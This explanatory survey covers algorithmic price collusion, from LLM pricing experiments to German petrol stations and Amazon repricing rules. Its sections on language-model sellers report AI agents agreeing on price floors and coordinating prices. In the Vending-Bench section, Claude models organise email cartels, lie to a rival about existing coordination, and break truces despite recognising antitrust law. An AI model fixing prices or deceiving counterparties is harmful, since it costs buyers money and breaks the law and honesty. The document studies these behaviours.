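Fish and colleagues first tried this with a single seller. After 100 periods, GPT-4 earned 99 percent of the highest possible profit in nearly every period. Four other models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, failed to find the best price. In a later test, GPT-4 settled on the best price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them after every period.

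If sellers changed prices every hour, a 300-period run with language models would take less than two weeks. At that rate, the Q-learning agents in the 2020 experiment would have needed decades, and their high prices mostly collapsed when they were paired with a new agent. Language models start each run with no shared history, so a change of partner should matter much less. When Fish and colleagues gave one seller prompt P1 and the other prompt P2, both still charged more than the competitive price. The P2 seller charged less than the P1 seller and earned more.

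### Copies of one model

Rival firms usually have different managers, who often make different choices. If the firms let the same language model set their prices, much of that difference disappears. The copies have the same training, so their choices differ only because of their instructions, the information they receive and some randomness in the model's output. Shared instructions would make their choices even more alike. Fish and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT Store, where users share custom versions of ChatGPT, already offers several that help with pricing.

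*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a post by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, gives examples of how similarly AI agents can behave. In one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started a software project at the same time, and 18 created a code branch with exactly the same name. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and run on different models.

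The team also placed three to eight agents in a pricing game, where all had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When the team removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

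Anthropic counts both results as collusion, but its account of the game omits the models' names, the exact instructions, the number of runs, the prices and the competitive benchmark. The missing prices matter most because, if the products were identical, ordinary competition would also lead sellers to the same price, just above the wholesale cost. Matching to the penny therefore suggests collusion only if the price was high. The agreed price floors are better evidence, although Anthropic doesn't report whether the agents kept to them.

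*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives this kind of detail for a similar game. Four sellers competed for 200 periods in a logit market where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. The prompt, a shortened P1, asked for maximum long-run profit and did not mention competitors' strategies. Each seller saw the last 20 periods and its own short notes, and could not send messages.

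Copies of the same model can set identical prices before seeing any competitor's price. In the first period, Gemini sellers charged 3.00 in all 220 cases, and Claude sellers charged 2.50 in all 220 of theirs.

In most runs with four Gemini or four Claude sellers, prices then fell and settled where sellers earned close to the monopoly profit. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, however, all four sellers stayed at 3.00, which the agents' notes described as a stable cooperative equilibrium. By the logit formula, 93 percent of buyers buy nothing at that price, and each seller earns less than half of what it would under competition.

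Sellers that use the same model don't necessarily reach a common price. GPT-5 nano sellers opened at widely varying prices and never settled. Half of the all-DeepSeek runs ended near the competitive price after the sellers repeatedly undercut each other by a cent. When agents behave alike, cooperation can also break down. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma that Anthropic ran, all the agents chose the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which lowered their rewards.

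### Markets with different models

A seller accused of coordinating prices might point out that its competitors use different software. Lee tested whether such differences keep prices competitive by running 11 combinations of the four models, 20 times each. The results cover the last 50 periods:

| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain Δ | Runs in which prices settled | Model that earned more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
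| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 | – |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 | – |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 | – |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 | – |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 of 20 | Claude |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 of 20 | DeepSeek |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 of 20 | DeepSeek |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 35% | 1 of 20 | Gemini |
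| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −4% | 3 of 20 | Claude |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −11% | 2 of 20 | DeepSeek |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 of 20 | Claude, narrowly |

Buyers can do badly even when sellers' profit gain is low. Four GPT sellers earned less than they would have under competition because their prices usually drifted far above the monopoly price and drove customers away. On average, buyers in the all-GPT and all-Gemini markets were worse off than under a monopoly.

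Mixing different models in a market did not reliably prevent high prices. The average profit gain was 31 percent in mixed markets and 40 percent in markets with a single model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The combination of Gemini and Claude was the most profitable. The DeepSeek sellers' profit gain rose from 24 percent when they competed only with each other to 87 percent when they competed with two Gemini sellers.

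The market with one of each model comes closest to supporting the defence, since half of its runs ended near the competitive price. But diversity may not be the reason, because this market had only one Gemini seller to hold the price up and included a GPT seller, which kept prices moving in nearly every market it entered. Markets with three copies of one model and one of another might separate these explanations, but Lee did not test them. The evidence for any single mixture is also limited, because most of the differences could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

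Lee cites a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. They compared pairs of sellers using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a market where firms choose quantities. Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of copies of the same model. Telling the models not to collude did not reduce collusion, but an outside enforcement mechanism did.

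In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the sellers that held prices up gained less than their rivals. Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. This small difference moved enough customers to give DeepSeek a profit gain of 87 percent, compared with 59 percent for Gemini. Lee compares this with older theories of price leadership, in which one firm supports a high price and its rivals profit by charging slightly less. An investigator who looks for the firm that gained most may therefore find one that did not lead the price increase.

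DeepSeek could keep this advantage because Gemini seldom responded. In the first 30 periods, Gemini and Claude sellers each responded to a new undercut by lowering their price in the next period about half the time. After period 30, Gemini sellers did so only 22 percent of the time and Claude sellers only 18 percent. Because they retaliated so rarely once prices had settled, it is hard to explain the high prices as a reward-punishment scheme. The models seem to have reached an acceptable price and stopped changing it.

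The sellers' notes don't support fear of price wars as a simple explanation for their pricing either. Claude's notes mentioned price wars in only 4 percent of cases, although all-Claude markets had the highest profit gain of the four single-model markets. DeepSeek's notes mentioned them in 53 percent, and all-DeepSeek markets had much lower prices, but DeepSeek may have been describing price wars already under way.

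All of these were cheap models with little or no reasoning, using one set of instructions. Lee expects the ranking of the models to become outdated quickly. The more lasting result is that a market's behaviour can depend heavily on one of its models, so the average of single-model tests is a poor guide to a mixed market.

Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up the market. Lee describes a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents ran two firms that could each supply the same two products. Without exchanging messages, each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. This saves on production costs but leaves buyers with only one supplier of each product.

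### Cartels formed by email

The testing company Andon Labs runs a simulation called Vending-Bench Arena, in which language models operate competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. The models negotiate with suppliers, set prices and can email each other. They are under strong pressure to make money. According to an unofficial summary titled *Andon Labs*, the instructions for a run with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview threatened to shut down the agents that earned least.

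In an early 2026 run, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. According to Inc., Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel and told one competitor it was already coordinating with the GPT-5.2 seller. This collusion was explicit, since the sellers could propose a price and ask for agreement, whereas those in Lee's markets had to infer everything from prices.

A later change to Anthropic's training reduced this behaviour. The company had trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, found that this contributed to misconduct, and left it out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the new model still took part in cartels, though less than earlier models, and that it earned less money in the simulation. Andon Labs found no cases of the deceptive behaviour it had seen in earlier models, so the change may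 have worked better against lying than against price-fixing. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, writes that lying, illegal cartels and threats to rivals all disappeared after the change, which overstates its effect on cartels.

The improvement did not last in later models. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

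In the next test, Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, and the models emailed each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Across the runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American cartel law, but it later proposed price floors and a division of products.

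The broken truces make it hard to judge how much these cartels would have cost customers. A cartel whose members cheat may raise prices only briefly, while sellers that never message each other can keep prices high for months. Some of Lee's simulated sellers did so, if each period is counted as a day.

Anthropic's own *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the same model as the company's most aligned so far on an automated audit of its behaviour. A model can evidently do well on a general audit and still try to fix prices when it can write to competitors and has a strong incentive to make money.

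## Pricing software at German petrol stations

Researchers know exactly which software each seller uses in a simulation, but real sellers rarely disclose it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure the software's effect despite this. It studies German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Profit margins rose at stations that seem to have adopted the software, but only if they had local rivals.

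Germany has unusually good data on fuel prices. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change in real time to a unit of the federal competition authority, so that apps can show drivers where fuel is cheapest. Pricing software can use the same data to track every competitor's prices. Assad and colleagues analysed prices of E5, the standard petrol, from 2016 to 2018.

### Working out which stations used the software

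The price records don't show how a station chose its prices. In a separate article with the same main title as the study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) explain that their team inferred the adoption of pricing software from four signs: how many times a day a station changed its prices, how quickly it reacted to rivals, how it responded to oil prices, and how it responded to local weather.

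For each sign, the researchers looked for the week when a station's behaviour changed most. They calculated an F-statistic for each possible week, which is high when behaviour before and after that week differs a lot compared with its usual variation. They counted a station as an adopter if the highest-scoring weeks for at least two signs fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this condition.

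Some week always has the highest score, even at a station where nothing important happened. If the four weeks were scattered at random over three years, roughly a quarter of stations would have two of them within four weeks of each other. The 20 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of adoption by itself. The timing is better evidence, because most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, and vendors' promotional material suggests that the software was spreading in Germany then.

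Swedish data support at least one of the four signs. For *Algoritmisk prissättning på drivmedelsmarknader*, a study for the Swedish Competition Authority, Friberg (2024) had the exact dates on which a few stations switched to AI pricing. These stations changed their prices much more often than comparable ones. But frequent changes can have other causes. *Competition in the road fuel sector* (Lundvall and Lindborg Lewis, 2024) reports that German stations changed prices once or twice a day when the reporting system began and up to about 20 times a day by 2024. A new pricing policy at a brand's head office could also cause several breaks at once without any new software.

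### What the instrument does

Assad and colleagues compared the change in margins at stations that adopted the software with the change at other stations over the same period. This controls for permanent differences between stations, such as a good location, and for events that affect the whole country, but not for the reasons a station adopted the software. For example, if a nearby competitor was about to close, the owner might buy the software just as margins were rising anyway.

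Economists handle this problem with an instrument, something that makes adoption more likely but affects margins only through adoption. The team used decisions by the stations' brands, because a head office may subsidise new software or help stations install it, as brands had done earlier with electronic payment. The team could not observe these decisions, so it substituted the share of a brand's stations that appeared to have adopted the software.

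An invented example shows how this works. Suppose 60 percent of brand X's stations adopt the software and 10 percent of brand Y's do. Across all their stations, adopters or not, margins rise by 0.5 cents per litre more at X than at Y. The estimate is

effect of adoption = difference in margin growth / difference in adoption = 0.5 / (0.60 − 0.10) = 1 cent per litre

The calculation compares whole brands, so it doesn't matter why a particular station adopted the software. Using an instrument of this kind, the team found that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. A 2020 draft had put the increase at roughly 9 percent for stations with competitors, according to *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* (2021).

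Mistakes in identifying adopters can also change the size of the estimated effect. Suppose the test had found only half the adopters at each brand, or 30 percent at X and 5 percent at Y. The same 0.5 cents would then be divided by 0.25, giving an estimate of 2 cents, twice the true effect. Such errors can't create an effect if they are equally common at every brand, so the finding that margins rose is more reliable than the figure of 15 percent. Clark and Ershov find it reassuring that this figure is close to the profit gains that software developers advertise in other settings, but developers have a reason to exaggerate those gains.

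The greater risk is that a brand's head office affected margins in some other way. It might have introduced the software together with a loyalty programme, or told its stations to aim for higher margins. As a check, the team tried a different instrument, local internet speed, which matters because most of this software runs in the cloud. According to the same review, the 2020 draft reported similar results with this instrument. Internet speed is also an imperfect instrument, because fast connections are more common in cities, where petrol margins may change for other reasons. But both instruments would have to be biased in the same direction to produce the same false result.

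### Margins with and without local rivals

Pricing software could raise margins without weakening competition by predicting demand better. It could raise the price when drivers are in a hurry and lower it when they are willing to shop around. A station would profit from this even if it had no competitors.

Assad and colleagues therefore compared different kinds of local market, which they defined by driving time. Friberg gives the numbers from the published paper. Of 14,565 stations, 526 had no local rival, 1,578 were in markets with two stations and 2,637 were in markets with three. Adopting the pricing software did not raise margins at stations without rivals. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by 36 percent, or 3.1 cents per litre, when all the stations adopted it, but did not rise when only some did.

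That is about 1.55 euros on a 50-litre tank. Clark and Ershov point out that studies of coordinated petrol pricing, including cartels, have found increases of similar size.

The result for stations without rivals is the best evidence against the idea that better prediction explains the rise in margins. It also eases doubts about the instrument, because a head office that told all its stations to raise their margins should have raised them at isolated stations too. But isolated stations are few, and if a fifth of them adopted the software, as in the country as a whole, the result rests on only about 105 adopters. Software that predicts what competitors will do would also be useless to a station that has none, so the comparison can't rule out this kind of prediction as a cause.

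The finding for markets where every station adopted may also rest on few cases. If stations had adopted independently, both would have adopted in only one in 25 two-station markets, or about 30. The actual number depends on which brands compete with each other. Misclassification is less of a worry here, because it would tend to blur the difference between partial and full adoption. For example, if the test had often missed the second adopter in a two-station market, margins should have appeared to rise in markets with one adopter.

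This pattern also counts against an explanation that needs no collusion. Friberg describes a model by the economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay in which one seller has software that reacts at once and the other changes its price slowly. In Friberg's example, production costs nothing and each seller's sales are

12 − 2 × own price + rival's price

If two sellers set their prices at the same moment, each charges 4. If one can always respond instantly, the slower seller charges 4.28, because it knows that a low price would only bring its rival's price down. The faster seller then charges 4.07, and both earn more than if they had set prices at the same moment. One fast seller is enough to raise both prices in this example, whereas in Germany a single station adopting the software made no measurable difference. There may still have been an effect too small to detect.

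### A rise that took more than a year

Friberg reports that in markets where every station adopted the software, margins rose gradually after the last one did so and reached their full increase only after more than a year. Better forecasts or cheaper price changes should have raised margins almost immediately. Assad and colleagues think the software needed time to learn that price cuts are unprofitable.

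The researchers looked for the reason in how stations reacted to one another. Once all the stations in a market had adopted pricing software, a station was more likely to respond to a rival's price cut within five minutes by lowering its own price. Its response to price increases didn't change. When a rival has such software, a station that undercuts it gains extra customers for only a few minutes, so the station's own software may in time learn not to undercut.

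This behaviour is closer to tacit collusion in the strict sense than that of the bandit algorithms discussed earlier, which never saw their rivals' prices. But quick matching is not necessarily punishment, since competitive sellers match price cuts too. Clark and Ershov describe the behaviour only as "somewhat analogous" to strategies that punish or match. We can't tell from the price data whether a station would have lost money by undercutting for longer. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso answered that question for Q-learning agents by calculating the best plan against each agent's frozen policy. Outsiders can't do the same for the German stations because nobody except the vendors and their customers has the policies.

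The learning would also have been far faster than in the 2020 simulations. Even a station that changes its price 20 times a day makes only 7,300 changes a year, while the Q-learning agents needed 850,000 periods on average with typical settings. Commercial programs have a head start because, according to Clark and Ershov, they first train on historical prices, sales and costs. They may also use better methods than Q-learning.

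However, people could have done some of the learning. Over a year, a station owner might notice that low prices no longer attract customers and change the software's targets, or the vendor might update its product. Clark and Ershov cite vendors' statements that most customers let the software run without intervention, but vendors are not independent sources. The data also end in 2018, about 18 months after most of the breaks, so the estimates for the second year after adoption come from a short period and only from markets where all the stations adopted early.

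### Unknown programs and a possible common vendor

Assad and colleagues call the software AI because its sellers advertise it that way. Friberg points out that many of the stations may have used fixed rules written by people. Later evidence from nearby countries makes this quite plausible. In Sweden, three of the four largest chains used rule-based software between 2021 and 2023, while only a handful of stations used AI. Dutch stations also use fixed rules much more often than programs that learn.

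Fixed rules could explain the quick responses to price cuts. In Swedish markets with two stations, Friberg found that stations with rule-based software reacted faster to cuts than stations where people set prices. A rule that always matches a cut within minutes can deter undercutting as well as anything a program learns. The slow rise in German margins is harder to explain with fixed rules, unless owners kept adjusting the rules or took a year to understand their competitors' rules.

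Rival stations may also have bought the same product. Harrington (2024) writes that stations across Germany widely adopted software developed by a2i Systems. If two competitors send their costs and sales to the same vendor, its program could use both sets of data to set both prices, which would be a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Drivers would still pay more, but the German evidence would not show that separately developed programs can raise prices without any connection between them.

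Clark and Ershov acknowledge that they cannot tell the two possibilities apart, because they don't know which product each station used. They suggest that competition authorities carry out a census of fuel-pricing software. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the vendors or petrol brands.

Competing firms that buy pricing software from the same developer don't necessarily charge higher prices. Friberg summarises an earlier model of this situation by Harrington. In the model, a program that raised the average price would give each firm a reason to refuse it and undercut the firms that used it. The developer therefore leaves the average price unchanged and makes prices respond more strongly to demand, which still costs consumers money. The German results don't fit this prediction, since average margins rose where every station adopted the software.

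Sweden provides a limited comparison, because two of its large petrol chains used fixed pricing rules from one supplier and a third used rules from another. Friberg found only small differences in pricing between local markets where both stations had the same supplier and markets where they had different ones. This suggests that sharing a supplier of fixed rules mattered little in Sweden, but it is weaker evidence about learning software that combines its customers' data.

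### Fuel pricing in other countries

Friberg's study of the Swedish AI stations is the closest to a replication with known adoption dates. The stations belonged to a single chain and switched to AI during 2022. Their prices changed more often and in smaller steps, and their margins were somewhat lower on average than those of similar stations. A later version, *Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025), adds that they charged relatively high prices during the afternoon peak in demand. This looks like the effect of better prediction, which the German team had tried to rule out as the cause of higher margins.

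This doesn't contradict the German result. The Swedish stations faced competitors without AI, and German margins also did not rise when only some stations in a market had adopted it. The Swedish data cover less than two years after the switch. Friberg warns against concluding that AI pricing is harmless, since the programs may need more time and have yet to compete against each other. Sweden also had no official feed of current prices, so competitors' prices probably had to be collected by hand, which would slow any program's response to a price cut.

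The Dutch competition authority, ACM, carried out an exploratory study of pricing software in 2026, after the war in Iran had made wholesale fuel prices more volatile. In November it concluded that algorithms do not lead to clearly higher prices at the pump, according to Nieuws.nl's *ACM ziet weinig invloed van algoritmes op benzineprijzen* (2026). More than half of Dutch stations use rule-based software to help set prices. Fewer than 10 percent use programs that search for the best price themselves, and this share has been fairly stable in recent years.

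The Dutch finding is reassuring about fixed rules but is a weak test of the German claim. If one station in ten uses learning software and stations adopt it independently, both stations will use it in only one neighbouring pair in a hundred. An increase limited to those places could easily go unnoticed in a national average. ACM sees no great risk to consumers because use of the software is limited, so its view could change if more stations adopt it.

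Fuel retailers can also keep prices high without software that learns. Until the Swedish authority intervened, the country's large chains published recommended prices on their websites. Lundvall and Lindborg Lewis found that Preem and OKQ8 usually followed a change by Circle K, the price leader, within an hour. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes a leading Australian retailer that started price increases at a handful of stations and waited for competitors to match them before continuing. Friberg cites a study of Australian petrol prices by Matthew Leisten of the US Federal Trade Commission, which concluded that the gradual price cuts were consistent with algorithms and the sudden increases with people intervening. People may therefore be responsible for part of the high margin at a station that uses pricing software.

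In the United States, the main dispute is about a shared vendor. In June 2026, drivers filed a proposed class action against Marathon, Circle K and other petrol companies in California over their use of Kalibrate, a widely used fuel-pricing program. The plaintiffs allege that the software discourages stations from pricing below their competitors by warning of a "downward spiral" (Rico, 2026, *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices*), and that it gave stations access to confidential information (ArentFox Schiff, *California's New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit*). No court has yet established any of this. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, the companies may have to hand over records of which stations used the software, when they started and what data they shared. Assad and colleagues lacked this information in Germany.

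## Automated repricing by online retailers

The pricing agents sold to online shops are called repricing software. Many follow a simple rule, such as charging a cent less than the cheapest competitor but never less than 12 dollars. Two field studies suggest that rules like this can lead to prices above the competitive level without any machine learning. One of them uses a repricing company's records, which show who used the software and when they switched it on. Researchers had to infer both for German petrol stations.

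It is hard to say how many sellers use these tools. Lee cites a 2016 study by Chen and colleagues that found them widespread on Amazon. Economists often say that two thirds of online sellers use pricing tools, a figure they attribute to a 2017 European Commission inquiry, and some were still citing it in 2025. *Pricing Algorithms Out of the Box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2025) reports that adoption is growing and that the products now range from fixed rules to self-learning AI.

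### Fast and slow shops

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied shops that change their prices at very different speeds. They recorded hourly prices for seven brands of allergy medicine, including Claritin and Zyrtec, from April 2018 to October 2019. The shops were Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens, but they are identified only by letter in the results. The last column compares prices for identical packages at the same moment.

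| Shop | When it changes prices | Products with a new price on an average day | Price compared with shop A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | At any hour | 37% | – |
| B | At any hour, but less often | 9% | 7% higher |
| C | Once a day, before dawn | 0.8% | 10% higher |
| D | Once a week, early on Sunday | 2% | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week, early on Sunday | 2% | 33% higher |

The fast shops seem to monitor the slow ones' prices. Brown and MacKay found that in the three days after D changed the price of a product, A changed its own price for that product 13 percent more often than in weeks when D left the price alone, and B did so 34 percent more often. Because the comparison is with other weeks, a Sunday routine at A or B can't explain the difference.

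### Why a fast reaction raises both prices

Friberg's petrol example illustrated Brown and MacKay's model, but their own example makes the reason for the price rise easier to see. Two sellers have no costs, and each one's sales are

1 − own price + rival's price

If both sellers set their prices at the same moment, each charges 1 and earns 1. Neither gains by charging more. If one raised its price to 1.10, its sales would drop to 0.90 and its profit to 0.99.

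Now suppose one seller, F, has software that tracks the price of the other, S, and immediately sets the price that earns F the most. With this demand, that price is half of (1 + S's price). If S raises its price to 1.10, F's price rises to 1.05. S's sales then drop only to 0.95, and its profit rises to 1.045. S can keep increasing its profit by raising its price up to 1.50, at which point F charges 1.25.

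| Situation | Price of S | Price of F | Profit of S | Profit of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices at the same moment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F can also change its price halfway through each period | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| F reacts instantly | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.56 |
| Both follow the rule "1 plus a third of the rival's price" | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Repricing software commits the faster retailer to responding to its slower rival's price, so the rival can count on the two prices moving together. The faster retailer doesn't need to make threats, because its response is simply its most profitable price at that moment. Brown and MacKay therefore treat these prices as the result of competition between unequal sellers, not collusion.

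Here S has a reason to keep its slow software. If it bought software as fast as F's, both sellers would again set prices at the same moment and earn 1 each. In the second row of the table, S earns 8 percent more by staying slow, though F gains more than S does. This counters the earlier objection to high prices from simple software, which was that owners would replace it with something better.

The last row is closer to tacit collusion. Both sellers automate, and their rules lead them to charge 1.50, the monopoly price in this market. Neither can gain by changing its own rule while the other's stays in place. But a seller would earn slightly more by charging 1.25 when its rival charges 1.50, so the high price lasts only if the owners leave their software alone between updates. An inspector would need detailed knowledge of demand to tell this rule from an ordinary competitive response. The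 model doesn't predict whether sellers would end up charging this price, since similar rules can support almost any pair of prices.

### How much of the price gap comes from speed

Brown and MacKay fitted a version of the model to the five shops and estimated that unequal repricing speeds raise average prices by 5.2 percent and profits by 9.6 percent, and reduce consumer surplus by 4.1 percent. If the same effects held for all the personal care products these shops sell online, worth about 6 billion dollars a year, customers would lose about 300 million dollars a year.

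The 5.2 percent estimate depends on the model, because none of the shops changed its speed during the study. The model assumes that fast shops react before slow ones have sold much. In the data, fast shops took two or three days to react, a large part of a week, so the estimate is probably too high.

The model's figures also suggest that D and E charge more than A mostly because of differences in demand, such as customers who would not consider another shop, rather than because they are slow to change prices. If all five shops set prices at the same moment, D would still charge 32 percent more than A, and E 36 percent more. With their actual speeds, the fitted gaps are slightly smaller, at 28 and 32 percent, because unequal speeds raise all five prices but raise A's by more than D's or E's.

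Shipping costs are a less likely explanation. A bottle of 90 tablets costs about as much to post as a bottle of 30, so Brown and MacKay used the prices of different sizes to estimate the part of the price that doesn't depend on the number of tablets. That part averaged about $5, but it wasn't consistently higher at the more expensive shops.

Nothing in the study suggests that the shops were in contact, and each shop's behaviour makes sense without contact. They may not have intended to raise prices either. A shop can buy fast software just to undercut its competitors, and a pharmacy chain may update its prices once a week because its systems predate online shopping. Customers could then be paying more because of a difference in speed that nobody planned.

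A study of petrol retailers by Byrne and colleagues (2025) comes closer to a before-and-after test. A legal settlement removed one retailer's ability to quickly observe and react to its competitors' prices. According to Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, the study found that unequal pricing speeds raise prices. This supports the mechanism in a different market, but it doesn't show how large the effect is for allergy medicine.

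The 2025 paper is a theoretical analysis of what a fast seller could do on purpose. The seller's software could hold a high price as long as the competitor charges a certain target price, and quickly undercut the competitor otherwise. If the owner leaves this rule in place for many periods, the competitor's best choice is to charge the target price, even if it cares only about today's profit, which would make ordinary tacit collusion impossible. The fast seller can earn more than its share of a cartel's profit, and customers can end up worse off than under a cartel.

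The competitor doesn't need to know about the software. If it tries a lower price, the fast seller cuts its price too, so the competitor gains few customers and concludes that its customers care little about price. The bandit sellers studied by Hansen, Misra and Pai made the same mistake by accident, but here one seller can cause it deliberately. In simulations, Brown and MacKay found that a learning competitor quickly reached the high price.

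Their paper gives no example of a firm doing this, but it cites the US Federal Trade Commission's 2023 lawsuit against Amazon, which alleges that the company automatically reacts to other retailers' price changes. According to the commission, Amazon has estimated that for thousands of popular products it can detect a price change almost anywhere on the internet within hours.

### Rules that push prices back up

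Amazon also hosts other sellers. It lists all offers for the same product on one page and puts one of them in the "Buy Box", the panel with the purchase button. Most customers buy from that panel, and a low price is the main way to get into it, so price competition should be fierce.

In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, the economist Leon Musolff studied two common rules that sellers choose from a menu in their repricing software. An undercutting rule sets the price slightly below the cheapest competitor's until it reaches a minimum, then keeps it there. A resetting rule also undercuts, but when the price reaches the minimum, the rule raises it back to a high level, which the seller hopes competitors will follow.

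Together, the two rules can produce an Edgeworth cycle, the pattern Klein used as a benchmark. Sellers undercut each other in small steps until one raises its price sharply. The others then raise theirs, and the undercutting starts again.

Suppose customers buy 20 − p units from the cheaper of two sellers, where p is its price, and production costs nothing. The monopoly price is 10, which earns 100 per period. The sellers take turns changing their prices. Seller U always charges 1 less than its rival. Seller R does the same, except that it raises its price to 16 when undercutting U would mean charging 4. R charges 16, U charges 15, R charges 14, and so on until U reaches 5. R then returns to 16, and U follows it to 15.

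Over a full cycle, U earns about 50 per period and R about 38, so together they make 89 percent of the monopoly profit. R earns less because it sells nothing while its price is 16. In Musolff's model, which has the same structure, R chooses the cycle that suits it best, and the average price over the cycle equals the monopoly price. Customers pay more than the monopoly price about half the time.

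This doesn't meet the strict definition of tacit collusion, though Musolff calls it that. Neither rule punishes a price cut, and U's rule is simply to undercut. The high prices also depend on the sellers choosing different rules. Two undercutters end up pricing at cost. So do two resetters, because neither can stop the other from pricing just below its cycle. With several undercutters in the market, a reset achieves nothing because they keep undercutting each other.

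### What happened to prices on Amazon

Musolff's data come from a repricing company and run from August 2018 to March 2020. Sellers that started using the software cut their prices by about 17 percent on average, and market prices fell by almost 10 percent. On the first day, sellers' prices dropped by 7 percent while the price in the Buy Box hardly moved. The Buy Box price was about 1 percent lower after five days, 5 percent lower after 15 and 9 percent lower after 60.

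The sudden drop on the first day is hard to attribute to anything but the software. The cause of the slow decline in market prices is less certain, because a seller may turn to the software when a product is about to lose value anyway. The software was not clearly profitable for its users either. On the 4,035 offers for which Musolff had sales records, sales and profits fell after the seller switched it on. These sellers had also told the company their costs, which suggests they were unusually sophisticated, so others may have done better.

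Resetting had the opposite effect. When a seller adopted a resetting rule in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, both competitors' prices and market prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent. Sellers might adopt such a rule when a price war has pushed prices unusually low, in which case some of the increase could have happened anyway.

An earlier analysis of the same data dealt with this problem by using a technical fault. The company's system sometimes failed to carry out scheduled resets because it was overloaded, for reasons mostly related to other products. On days when the reset took place, competitors' prices were about 1.2 percent higher and the Buy Box price about 1.9 percent higher than on days when it failed. This is good evidence that resets raise competitors' prices. It gives less support to the 11.4 percent figure, because it compares single days and cannot show the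 effect of months of resetting.

Price cycles were still rare. A product had exactly one cycling seller 1.5 percent of the time, and two or more less often than that. Musolff's test missed some cycles because it was strict, requiring at least seven consecutive price cuts per cycle and at least four consecutive cycles. Even so, repricing software probably lowered prices on Amazon overall in this period, though that could change. In the model, undercutting spreads first because it works well against sellers who seldom change their prices. As undercutters meet each other more often and their profits disappear, some switch to resetting, and average prices rise.

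### Who meant prices to rise

The owners' intentions are much clearer here than in the allergy study. A seller that chooses a resetting rule wants its competitors to raise their prices, and one repricing company advertised resets as a way to drive prices back up "across all competition". Sellers with day-long cycles nearly always reset around four in the morning, Chicago time, when a high price loses few sales. The undercutting seller may not have such a plan, although it earns more from the cycle than the seller that resets.

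The study contains no sign that sellers agreed on their rules. Some competitors may have used the same repricing company, which would raise the possibility of a hub-and-spoke arrangement. But in Musolff's model, a company that gave all its customers the same rule would drive their prices down to cost. To keep prices high, it would have to give competing sellers different rules, and the study does not report any company doing this.

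Evidence from Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium, also suggests that the effect of repricing software depends on who else is using it. In *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, Wieting and Sapi followed about 2,800 popular products there for more than two months. They found that sellers with pricing algorithms could either raise or lower the Buy Box price, and that these sellers benefited from each other's presence. Wieting and Sapi consider this consistent with collusion. A mixture of undercutting and resetting rules could produce the same pattern, and an investigator who read only the undercutting seller's rule would see only price competition.

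## Shared pricing software for apartments and hotels

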